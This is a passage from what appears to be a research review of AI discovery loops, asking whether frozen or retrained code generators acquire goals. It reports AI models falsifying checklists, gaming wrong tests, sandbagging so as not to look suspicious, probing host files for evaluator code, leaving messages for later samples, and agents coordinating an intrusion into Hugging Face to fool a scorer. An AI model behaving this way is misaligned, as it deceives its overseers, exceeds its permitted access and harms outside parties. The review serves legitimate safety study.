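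These results should be discounted somewhat because the prompts alternated between telling the model to try something new and telling it to build on its best attempts, so the model was partly following instructions. But premise 2 is that only weight changes driven by the score can make a model pursue that score, and an instruction in the prompt doesn't change the weights.

An older result comes close to the score-reversal test. According to Song and colleagues, Laskin and others trained small networks in 2023 on repeated-choice problems, in which the network has to learn which options give higher rewards. The networks were then frozen and given new problems in which the best options were the opposite of those in training, and they still improved with experience. These networks received the new rewards in their input, unlike a generator with a fixed prompt.

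So premise 2 is false as stated. A weaker claim still holds: a generator cannot respond to a score if its prompt contains no information about that score. FunSearch's prompt contains very little such information, so step 3 is close to true of its generator. AlphaEvolve's designers included scores and a description of the evaluator in the prompt so that the generator would use them, and its fixed weights give no reason to think that it ignores them.

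### When the feedback is wrong

In-context reward hacking occurs when feedback in the prompt leads a frozen model towards outputs that score well without doing what people intended. Pan and others described it in 2024, and later researchers have measured how strong it can get.

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a task they could not complete honestly. The model had a checklist of research jobs it had not done, and it got a high reward only if it edited the file to make the jobs look finished. After each failure, the software showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to improve. The attempt and the reflection stayed in the prompt for the next try.

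GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate single tries, but with reflection it did so in 2 per cent of runs. Among the other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent, and more capable models tended to falsify it in fewer tries.

Extra tries alone don't account for the increase. The highest true success rate that would plausibly produce no successes in 10,000 tries is about 3 in 10,000. If a run allows ten tries, as in a companion experiment with GPT-4o-mini, independent tries at that rate would succeed in only about 0.3 per cent of runs. The rest of the increase has to come from the information the model received about its earlier attempts.

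The design strongly encouraged cheating, though, because cheating was the only way to get a high reward and the prompt asked the model to do better. Reflection alone also never led a model to rewrite its own reward function, the most serious form of cheating that McKee-Reid and colleagues tested.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, studied a more everyday situation, in which some of the tests for a program are wrong. In each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two of the visible tests. Each of six models wrote a program, saw one test that it failed, and revised the program, for up to eight rounds. Correct hidden tests measured whether the program worked. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse on the hidden tests as the rounds went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept improving on the unaltered problems.

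The experiment shows that wrong feedback can lead a frozen model away from a correct program, but it is weak evidence that the model was trying to score well. Few models erred mainly by hard-coding the wrong answers. For most, 40 to 70 per cent of the errors came from programs that no longer solved the stated problem, often because the model had decided that it had misread the problem. A conscientious programmer who trusted the tests might do the same. GPT-5 often revised its program to satisfy a wrong test and then changed it back when a correct test appeared, which looks more like following the latest feedback than following a plan.

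### What earlier training leaves behind

Premise 4 assumes the generator starts the loop with no goals of its own. But its weights come from earlier training, which for many current models included reinforcement learning. Any disposition this training produced is still in the weights when the loop starts.

The *COBALT* experiments give a small example. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two eight-billion-weight models to write and revise code, and counted how often wrong tests misled each one. Training raised the count from 61 to 196 for one model and from 229 to 855 for the other. The second model wrote wrong answers straight into the code 435 times, up from 73. The rewards in training came from correct tests, so nobody had rewarded this behaviour. The models had apparently learned to rely on feedback and kept doing so when it was wrong. When the researchers added examples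 with wrong feedback to the training, the second model's count fell to 85. The weights were fixed during every count, and the differences between the counts come from training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines something closer to a goal. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automatic procedure that scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to measure because a model that serves the grader and one that serves the user behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

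They separated the two by changing what the model treated as true. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. If R is how often a copy shows a certain behaviour, the measure is

R(grader wants it, leadership does not) − R(leadership wants it, grader does not).

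The score is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the leadership. The researchers did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and respond to that.

The main subject was OpenAI's o3 model, tested at four points during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then gets a programming task that it can complete only by using that tool. The late version broke its promise in 87 per cent of runs when, according to its documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences swapped, it did so in 9 per cent, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, a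 difference of 16 points.

The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it learned from any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finished tasks didn't make an honest model dishonest. The change came from the opposite documents, after which the model kept its promise in most runs. Its honesty apparently depended heavily on who was grading. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

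Højmark and colleagues also tested the model on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some sets and mixed on others. They cannot rule out that the two kinds of document differed in some way they overlooked, and the versions they tested are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

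Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that before any special training it already shifted towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average. After others had trained it to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. The smaller gpt-oss-20b served as a frozen generator in the Hill Sampling experiments. The larger model's result may not hold for the smaller one, but models with this kind of training history are clearly used as generators in discovery loops.

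A model disposed to seek reward needs to know what is rewarded, and the prompt can tell it. In one selected transcript, a user asks o3 for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt shows that a grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number. AlphaEvolve's prompts routinely describe the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is sound, a reward-seeking generator and a helpful one would try to write the same programs, and nobody could tell them apart from the results. They would behave differently only where a program could raise its score without better solving the intended problem.

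The evidence is thinner for premise 4, which concerns goals other than the score. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek approval for some further end, such as avoiding later changes to itself, and that their measure doesn't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. It chose its answer for the effect on the people checking it, which is what Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom feared from an oracle. This single case does not show that the model had a lasting aim, but it does show that premise 4 needs evidence about the particular model and can't be assumed just because the weights are fixed.

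### Whether "goal" is the right word

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object to the word "goal", arguing that training has given the model many habits and that the prompt or the invented documents bring out some of them. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model can act in ways that earn high rewards without representing reward.

A habit differs from a goal in what the model does when the old behaviour stops earning reward. Suppose a model has learned to mark difficult tests so that the software skips them. A model with only a habit will keep doing this after it learns that the grader checks for skipped tests, whereas a model pursuing the reward will look for another method. The o3 results are more like the second case. The late version tended to follow the grader's supposed preference whichever way the documents described it, and a fixed habit of writing double quotation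 marks could not have produced both results.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a narrower notion of goal-directedness and measures how far a model applies its abilities to a goal that someone has given it. This separates a model that cannot do a task from one that could but makes little effort. By this standard, a weak generator that does its best on cap sets is more goal-directed than a strong one that doesn't. The measure is useful for judging generators, but we can learn little from it about goals that nobody assigned.

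*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model has a goal. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a model with a bad goal may behave well while doing so is useful to it. The study therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The behaviour of the language model agent it examined held up when the task changed without becoming harder or easier, as one would expect of something with a goal, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals also affected it.

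The answer also depends on which of the earlier definitions is used. Kenton and colleagues exclude most frozen systems for not adapting, but a model that reads new scores in its prompt does adapt, at least while those scores remain in the prompt. The kind of preference Bengio and colleagues describe does not require adaptation. Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search, which none of the behavioural tests can establish.

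Someone who runs a discovery loop doesn't need to settle this dispute. In practice, it matters whether the generator would write different programs if the score rewarded something else, or if the generator were told that it did, and an experimenter can test both.

### The program database as memory

The program database connects otherwise separate samples from a single-call generator. When the loop selects a stored program as a parent, the prompt for a later sample includes that program word for word, including any comments and variable names.

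Much of that text then passes to the next generation. *QUBE*, by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *COBALT*), measured how much each new FunSearch program differed from the nearer of its two parents, as a share of its length. The difference stayed relatively low throughout the run. New programs were therefore mostly variations on what the generator had just read, and a harmless feature could survive for many generations.

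Stored text can also carry a disposition that is in no model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a working system in which one language model judged another's explanations of the defects it had found. Changing the second model's instructions so that it used vocabulary the judge favoured raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but did not change the model's precision in identifying defects. Once stored, the new instructions would affect every later request. The system as a whole could adapt to its judge without any change in weights, and the same could happen with the instructions that AlphaEvolve evolves for its own prompts. This is an observation from one system, not a controlled experiment. However, keeping the instructions that score well is enough to cause such adaptation, even if no model is trying to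 mislead the judge.

To deliberately use the database to leave messages for later samples, a generator would have to meet several conditions at once. It would have to recognise from its prompt that later samples will read what it writes, and it would have to favour some outcome beyond the present request. Later samples would have to favour the same outcome, since they would be the ones to bring it about. Their identical weights make this condition easier to meet. They would also have to understand the message without remembering writing it.

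The message would then have to survive selection, which FunSearch's selection rule makes difficult because the message would have to be brief and appear in one of the best programs on its island. FunSearch's prompt also contains few clues that a loop exists, other than the numbered function names.

Other designs leave more room for messages. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts a persistent agent on each island, and every agent can open any program in a shared archive, including programs from other islands. The archive also keeps failed programs, with the agent's description of each one. A message there would not need a high score to remain readable, although the system highlights only the better programs to other agents.

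A program's printed output, which AlphaEvolve usually includes in later prompts, is another possible channel. Peng and colleagues give the agents in their system scores and a short error report but withhold printed text, because a program could otherwise print facts about the hidden test data for the agents to read. Their concern is leaked test data rather than scheming, but they still treat a candidate program as something that can carry information back to the model.

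The ordinary use of this memory is well documented, since a loop with feedback could not work without it. Deliberate messages are harder to detect. Peng and colleagues' main comparison turns off the agents' own experiments in one version but keeps the archive in both, so it can't show what the agents gain from reading one another's work or whether they hide anything there. A better test would rewrite every program before it enters a prompt, changing the variable names and removing the comments but keeping the same function. If the generator's behaviour then changed in a way that losing useful explanations could not account for, that would be a reason to look for messages.

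The nearest example in the experiments above comes from *Honesty to Subterfuge*. In one transcript, the model first reports truthfully that its checklist is incomplete. Asked to reflect on its low reward, it writes a plan to claim otherwise, then carries out the plan on the next attempt. The text served as its memory. But this is far from a hidden message between separate requests. The plan was in plain view, the researchers had asked for a reflection, and they had already trained this copy of the model on two easier tasks that rewarded gaming.

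### Frozen agents

Even if all the premises about the score had been true, fixed weights would not have made the model safe. Deep Blue ran the same program throughout a game of chess, and it chose every move to win. The reset that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed would have left their oracle's utility function unchanged. A company could deploy an oracle with fixed weights, much as companies do with ordinary chatbots between updates. If training had given the oracle a goal, it would still choose answers to serve that goal.

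Learning can also take place without a goal, as with the image classifier that Bengio and colleagues describe. Whether the weights change and whether the system pursues something are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Chooses outputs to serve a goal | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights fixed** | The 2012 oracle, reset to the same state after every answer | FunSearch's generator, as far as the evidence goes, completing a function from two earlier ones |
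| **Weights being updated** | The late version of o3 while its reinforcement learning continues, if reward-seeking counts as a goal | An image classifier in training that earns rewards only for accurate probabilities |

AlphaEvolve's generator belongs in the top row, but its column is hard to determine. The column depends on what training left in Gemini's weights and on what each prompt contains, and the prompts change thousands of times during a run.

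## Loops that retrain the model or give it tools and memory

AlphaEvolve's generator keeps the same weights for a whole run and writes each candidate in one request. Some newer systems retrain the generator during the search on the scores of its own programs. Others keep the weights fixed but replace the single request with a persistent agent, a model that works over many steps with tools and memory before it submits a candidate. The two changes are independent, and they bring back different parts of the oracle from 2012.

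### Retraining between rounds of search

FunSearch uses its scores only to choose which programs go into later prompts. *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) presents EvoTune, which also uses scores to train the model. EvoTune alternates between searching and training.

The search phase works much like FunSearch, except that the prompt also includes the scores of the two earlier programs and a short description of the problem.

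After a set number of rounds, EvoTune pauses the search and turns its record of the run into training data. It splits the programs generated from each prompt into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, then randomly pairs programs from the two halves. It also pairs programs that failed with programs that ran, and it discards pairs in which even the better program is weak.

The model then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred outputs more likely. For any program, let u be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. If u₊ belongs to the better program of a pair and u₋ to the worse one, training lowers

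−log σ(β/u₋ − β/u₊),

where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant. This quantity falls when the better program becomes more likely or the worse one less likely. Only the order of the two scores enters the formula, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

EvoTune uses −1/u where the better-known version of the method uses log u. With −1/u, β/u₊ becomes very large if a good program becomes much less likely than it used to be, so training works against losing any kind of good program. On bin packing, EvoTune's version found better programs, with a wider variety of scores, than the better-known version did.

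### Retraining after every batch

The system in *ThetaEvolve* trains more often. At each step it picks 32 parent programs, has the model write 16 revisions of each, scores all 512 and updates the weights. The reward is the evaluator's score, rescaled on some problems. Failed revisions get negative rewards, from −0.4 for a response that contains no edit to −0.1 for a program that runs but produces an invalid answer. The training method, GRPO, compares each revision's reward with the average for revisions of the same parent, then makes those above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

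ThetaEvolve's reward penalises any program that matches one already in the database. Most changes to a strong program make it worse, so without this penalty, training could easily teach the model to earn a good reward by returning the program unchanged.

GRPO pushes up the average reward. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a discovery needs only one excellent program and the model has no further job afterwards. Their system, TTT-Discover, also trains after every 512 programs, but for each starting solution it maximises

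log E[exp(βR)],

where R is a program's score and E is the average over the programs that the model writes from that starting solution. The larger β is, the more the best programs dominate.

In the earlier made-up example, one model scores 100 once in a hundred tries and 50 otherwise, while the other always scores 60. Dividing the objective by β converts it to points. At β = 0.01, the erratic model gets about 51 points and the steady one 60, so training would favour the steady one. At β = 0.2, the erratic model gets 77, so training would favour it instead. TTT-Discover adjusts β for each starting solution so that no single update changes the model too much, and it adds a penalty for drifting from the original model.

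TTT-Discover chooses its starting solutions from earlier ones, favouring those whose best offspring scored well, with a bonus for those the search has seldom tried. The rule in *QUBE* is similar but uses the offspring's average score.

### What retraining gains

All three groups compared a retrained model with a frozen version of the same model. The table gives some of their results. For TTT-Discover, the frozen result is the better of OpenEvolve and the best of 25,600 independent samples.

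| System and model | Problem | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTune, Llama 3.2 1B | Bin packing, gap from the optimum (lower is better) | 4.35 | 3.73 |
| EvoTune, Granite 3.1 2B | Bin packing, gap from the optimum (lower) | 3.33 | 3.18 |
| ThetaEvolve, a 1.5-billion-weight model | Circle packing (higher) | 2.2491 | 2.5225 |
| ThetaEvolve, an 8-billion-weight model | Circle packing (higher) | 2.6359834 | 2.6359857 |
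| ThetaEvolve, an 8-billion-weight model | Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5084 | 1.4930 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |

EvoTune consistently beat the frozen loop across three models and three problems, with results averaged over ten runs each. However, Surina and colleagues allowed both versions the same number of programs, which doesn't account for the extra computing that training needs. On bin packing, the choice of model also mattered more than training, as the frozen Granite model did better than the retrained Llama model.

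ThetaEvolve's retrained runs did better than the frozen runs in the table, even though the frozen runs had more attempts, three times as many for the smaller model. On circle packing, the gain was large for the smaller model but only about two millionths for the larger one.

TTT-Discover reports its minimum overlap result as a record, but frozen models had come close. The best of 25,600 samples beat AlphaEvolve's published 0.380924, and Hill Sampling reached 0.380882 with a smaller frozen model. The OpenEvolve baseline was also at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that they left too little room for many responses.

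The most informative comparison comes from a contest to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues varied the training and the choice of starting solution separately, keeping the number of samples the same. The figures are running times in microseconds, and the best human entry took 1,371.

| | Always from the original program | From earlier solutions |
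|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training on the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training with TTT-Discover's objective | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training achieved almost nothing without the database of earlier solutions. Reusing those solutions cut the time by more than 60 per cent without any training, and adding training then cut it by another 42 per cent. *ThetaEvolve* reports a similar pattern, in which a retrained model that always started from the original program did worse than a frozen model that built on its own results.

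Training on the average score added very little, even with the database. That fits the Hill Sampling experiments, where weight updates raised the average score but lowered the best one. It also fits EvoTune, where nearly every training run raised the average but improving the best programs took careful tuning. However, the kernel figures seem to come from a single run per version, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

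Retraining is also fairly expensive. A TTT-Discover run costs about $500. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used a loop with frozen models and spent at most $30 per case. They looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible in which no three rows and three columns meet only in ones. They settled the exact maximum for three grid sizes. Nobody has run the two methods on the same version of this problem, so the costs don't show which method is better value.

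### What the weights now hold

Retraining puts patterns shared by high-scoring programs into the generator's weights, so the patterns affect its output even when the prompt contains none of those programs. Deleting the database would therefore no longer erase everything gained from the run.

This also changes the result of the score-reversal test, even for a fixed prompt. Reversing the scores in EvoTune would swap the better and worse program in each scored pair, so the generator would write different programs after the next training phase.

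Retraining therefore restores the part of the oracle that the frozen generator most clearly lacked, a disposition shaped by reward. It does not restore planning over several steps in the same way. All three systems reward the model for a program's own score and not for what later programs make of it, so the reward is episodic in Armstrong and O'Rourke's terms. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover also judge each descendant against others from the same starting point, so a benefit that a program passes to all its descendants largely cancels out in training. The selection rule may still favour such a program, but that affects the database and not the weights.

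How long the learning lasts depends on what people do with the weights. EvoTune begins every training phase from the original model and trains on pairs from the whole run, so the software could rebuild the trained weights from the stored record. TTT-Discover outputs the best program and retrains the model only to find it.

*ThetaEvolve* reports that training a model during one search can help it in later searches, even on other problems. The researchers trained a small model on circle packing for 150 steps, froze it and ran it in new searches. It improved faster than the original model on circle packing. It also did better on average on problems it had not trained on, often matching models trained on those problems, though its best scores on them improved only slightly.

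### Whether one problem can produce a goal

The model seems to have carried over a skill at improving programs, which doesn't imply that it acquired a goal. A chess player may do well at another board game without caring about winning in general. Similarly, a short training run on one checkable problem may make a model better at editing code without making it more inclined to pursue high scores.

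*ThetaEvolve* ruled out the explanation that the model had only learned to format its edits properly. The paper describes training another copy with a reward for any well-formed edit that changed the program. On the third autocorrelation inequality, this copy's best result was worse than the frozen model's. So the first model had learned something useful about improving programs from the evaluator's scores. But a model with a general goal of scoring well would also have done better on new problems, so the transfer experiment cannot distinguish such a goal from learned skill at improving programs.

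Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 grew during a long reinforcement learning run, which is very different from 50 updates on one kernel. But in the *COBALT* experiments, training on correct tests left models more easily misled by wrong ones, so a disposition can spread beyond the cases that the training rewarded.

None of the three retraining papers measured what its model does when the score rewards something other than the intended task. Researchers could test this by giving the circle-packing model and the original model a new problem with a known flaw in the evaluator, describing the flaw in the prompt, and counting how often each model exploits it. Until someone does this, the reply is plausible for a brief run whose weights nobody keeps. It is weaker if developers keep the weights and train on many problems at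 once, which *ThetaEvolve* suggests as a possible addition to ordinary model training.

### The slow route through later models

A loop can also change its generator without retraining it during a run. Novikov and colleagues describe two ways for AlphaEvolve's results to reach later Gemini models, each with quite different consequences.

Faster code from a discovery loop has already shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. Such code lets developers train more for the same money, but it does not teach the next model to prefer high scores. The effect is also small, since ten such savings in a row would shorten training by just under 10 per cent. Similarly, TTT-Discover's kernel speeds up an operation used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

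The other is the proposal to train future models on what AlphaEvolve finds. This would put the loop's selection into the weights, much as EvoTune does, because the training text would consist of programs that had survived because of their scores. It would restore the same assumption about the oracle, but over months instead of hours. People would have time to inspect the programs before training on them, but the effects would last and reach everyone who used the new model, including people who had never run a discovery loop.

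Someone who examined each run separately would see only frozen models, even if each new model had been trained on the previous model's output.

### An agent on every island

The persistent agents in AgenticEvolve, a system built by Peng and colleagues, also have fixed weights. Each of the system's three islands has one agent, a language model in a continuing conversation with the software around it. The agent can read and edit its candidate program and submit it for formal evaluation up to 30 times in a run. Between submissions, it can write its own test scripts and run them up to ten times.

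The conversation serves as the agent's memory. When it grows too long, the software prompts the agent to summarize what failed and why, what its experiments established, its current hypotheses and its next steps. A new conversation starts from that summary and the current program. This is nearly the reverse of the reset that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested for their oracle.

Peng and colleagues compared AgenticEvolve with OpenEvolve and with a version of AgenticEvolve whose agents could not run experiments. They used three models on two tasks, bin packing and job scheduling, with five runs each. The agents knew how the test cases had been generated but could not see them.

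The full version had the best average in every case. In bin packing with DeepSeek's model, it used 3.4 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.5 per cent without experiments and 5.7 per cent for OpenEvolve, which had about twice as many evaluations. Nine of the twelve differences between the full version and its two rivals were statistically significant. The version without experiments never differed significantly from OpenEvolve, so a lasting conversation on its own brought no measurable benefit, though five runs may be too few to detect a modest one.

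With the experiments, AgenticEvolve cost several times as much as the version without them. Nobody has tested whether that version would perform as well if the difference were spent on more evaluations.

In one bin packing run, the agent used its scripts to generate 400 test sequences and found that 58 per cent of the wasted space was in bins with too little room left for any item. It then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given the room it had left, and turned the estimate into a placement rule with 13 adjustable numbers. It tuned those numbers on its own sequences and submitted the program. The excess fell from 6.55 to 5.39 per cent with a single formal evaluation.

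In FunSearch, nearly all the testing and discarding of candidates happens in the loop. Here the agent did much of this before submitting anything to the loop. Because the program generator now does some selection itself, a baseline taken from its first submissions would already include some selection for high scores. The shift was even clearer on equation-finding problems. Across twelve problems, the full version used 316 formal evaluations and recovered the right form of eleven equations, while the version without experiments used 3,988 and recovered six. Each method had only one run per problem.

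### Planning and access

A persistent agent can give up something now for a benefit later, which a single-call generator has little opportunity to do. In the clearest example, researchers had removed an agent's ability to run experiments, and the agent used some of its submissions to run them anyway. Each submission used up part of its evaluation budget, and a failed one earned no score. The agent first submitted a program to check whether error messages would come back to it. It then submitted one that compared about 150 packing rules on made-up data and reported the ranking in an error message.

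The scripts also give the agent some access to its surroundings, which physical isolation was supposed to deny the oracle. Peng and colleagues ran the scripts as ordinary processes on the host computer, without a sandbox to block access to other files. They relied instead on instructions and an audit afterwards.

The audit found several attempts to access hidden information. Three scripts tried to reconstruct the hidden packing or scheduling cases from the scores, and failed. On one equation problem, an error message revealed the evaluator's file path. A script then searched the host's home and temporary folders for the evaluator's code and tried to load it, although the agent's instructions told it to stay in its own directory. This attempt also failed, and the agent did not try again. In an earlier run, which the researchers discarded and repeated, a program had used such a path to find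 the training data.

Such attempts were not typical. In the 90 packing and scheduling runs, 120 failed evaluations revealed the evaluator's location, but no program or script used it. Explaining the attempts that did occur doesn't require a goal inherited from training, because the prompt had told the agents to improve the score. But they show that a model with fixed weights can look for information outside its task when it has the tools.

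### Agents that revise their own instructions

In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, Yu and Yang (2026) let the agents evolve along with the programs. The underlying model, GPT 5.4 in OpenAI's Codex software, stays fixed, but the set of files that gives it guidance and skills evolves. Yu and Yang call each version of these files an agent.

In every round, two agents receive identical workspaces containing earlier solutions, earlier agents and logs of those agents' work. Each writes a new solution and may revise its own guidance. The evaluator scores both solutions, and the agent with the better one gains rating points under the Elo system used in chess. Agents with higher ratings are more likely to run in later rounds.

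Yu and Yang used the system to redesign part of a neural network that infers a physical law from examples. The original network was trained with five examples at a time and failed badly when given more. The evolved designs could handle ten.

Yu and Yang compared continuous evolution with two controls. One kept the initial guidance throughout, and the other kept the best-rated guidance from a finished run. Both runs with continuous evolution ended at almost the same low error. One run with the initial guidance came close to that error and the other did clearly worse, while one run with the best-rated guidance did worst. They conclude that agents must keep adapting as the search moves from broad exploration to refinement.

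Two runs per version are too few to support so firm a conclusion. The ratings are also unreliable. With two agents per round and 15 rounds, a run has only 15 contests, and a revised agent inherits its predecessor's rating. The best-rated guidance may therefore never have competed in its final form.

Even so, the design brings back reward-shaped dispositions without changing the weights. Guidance survives because the programs written under it scored well, and it then shapes the model's approach in later rounds. One entry described a design that was doing well and gave its purpose as steering later runs away from another design. A later entry in the same run withdrew some of the earlier advice. Such messages between sessions would be hard to pass through FunSearch's database. Here the designers asked for them, and anyone can read or delete them, which nobody can yet do with a disposition stored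 in a model's weights.

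## Oracle risks that need an agent

Yu and Yang's agents left advice for later sessions because their designers had asked them to. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried about an oracle that would do such things unasked, for purposes of its own. Several of the dangers they described in 2012 can arise only if the answerer pursues something, and the arguments for them draw on five assumptions:

- The oracle prefers some states of the world beyond the answer itself.
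- It can predict how a reader will react.
- It knows enough about its situation, for instance that people are testing it.
- It persists, carrying an aim or some knowledge from one step to the next.
- It has a channel, a route from its output to whatever it wants to affect.

Few of the risks need all five, and usually one assumption does most of the work.

### Persuading the keepers and slanting the answers

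To talk its supervisors into releasing it, an oracle has to prefer being free, know that people are confining it and reading its answers, and predict what would persuade them. It also has to be allowed enough text to make its case, but it doesn't need persistence, because a single output is enough in the escape model. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to convince another, playing the supervisor, to let it out. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often, so a supervisor's resolve is a weak safeguard.

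The risk that an oracle will persuade people to release it depends on the oracle preferring release. Without that preference, it might have no reason to write a plea, even if it could write an irresistible one.

FunSearch's generator is a set of weights that runs when other software sends it a request, so it isn't obvious what release would mean for it. The nearest equivalent would be persuading people to give it tools or to run its programs with more access. People would see its text only as comments in the few programs they read, and FunSearch favours short programs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model can also grade programs for qualities such as simplicity. If a loop retrained its generator on those grades, training would reward any text that raised them. The generator could learn to persuade in this way, although it would be persuading a model with no power to release it.

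Slanting a prediction also takes a preference, this time about what readers do with the answer. Suppose the oracle's honest estimate of some figure is μ and it loses (o − μ)² points for answering o. Suppose also that each extra unit in the answer leads readers to do something worth c points to the oracle. It then maximises

−(o − μ)² + c × o,

and its best answer is o = μ + c/2. With c = 0.2, the answer is 0.1 too high. That error costs the oracle 0.01 points in accuracy and gains it 0.02 points from the readers' behaviour. Any value of c except zero produces some slant, because a very small error costs almost nothing when the penalty is squared. A small slant is also hard to detect. If the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, it takes about 1,600 of them for a bias of 0.1 to reach two standard errors.

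In a discovery loop, the evaluator scores the program itself, so a slanted program usually scores lower. But many different programs build cap sets of the same size, and a generator could favour some of them without lowering its score. Retraining on scores would not remove that bias, because tied programs get the same reward. A persistent agent can slant more of its output because it also writes summaries and explanations, which the evaluator doesn't score.

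### Getting resources to answer better

An oracle doesn't need an unusual goal to have a reason to seek resources. Even one whose only goal is to answer accurately could benefit from more computers, more data or access to the correct answers. But it has to know that these things exist and be able to get them before its answer is due. The argument therefore depends on the oracle persisting long enough to get them and having a channel through which they can reach it.

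A single-call generator finishes its answer before it can receive anything back. It can write a program that takes more than its share of computing time when the evaluator runs it, and retraining would reinforce this if it raised the score. But the program, not the generator, would be using that time, within whatever limits the evaluator enforces.

A persistent agent can look for resources while it works. One of the agents in AgenticEvolve searched the host computer for the evaluator's code but didn't find it. In July 2026, agents went much further during a test at OpenAI.

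### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone on breaking into one piece of software through one specified weakness. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did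 not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking switched off for the test.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Most of those that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible to solve as specified. They soon worked out what answer would pass, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it as well. It didn't, so they could have passed by submitting the answer. Instead, they tried to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, hoping to find clues at Hugging Face.

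METR analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The counts support METR's account better, but an AI model classified the reasoning and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. Both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test in a way its designers had not allowed, and METR found that the agents often recognised this in their reasoning.

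This closely matches the 2012 argument about resources. The agents were trying to pass, they had time and tools, and the limits of the task rarely held them back. They did not need to seek freedom or power for its own sake. According to OpenAI, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents allowed more reasoning could also be more likely to take part.

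These were evaluation runs, so the models' weights were presumably fixed, but earlier training had still shaped their behavior. OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded a model for probing its surroundings when the tools it expected were missing. This probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model.

The incident is therefore strong evidence that persistent agents with fixed weights can seek resources outside their task. It is much weaker evidence about single-call generators, because the agents relied on noticing one another, posting questions, waiting for replies, and trying again after failures, none of which such a generator can do. A disposition that training left in the weights might also affect a single-call generator, but nobody measured that here.

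The setting was also unusual, even for agents. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

### Messages and copies

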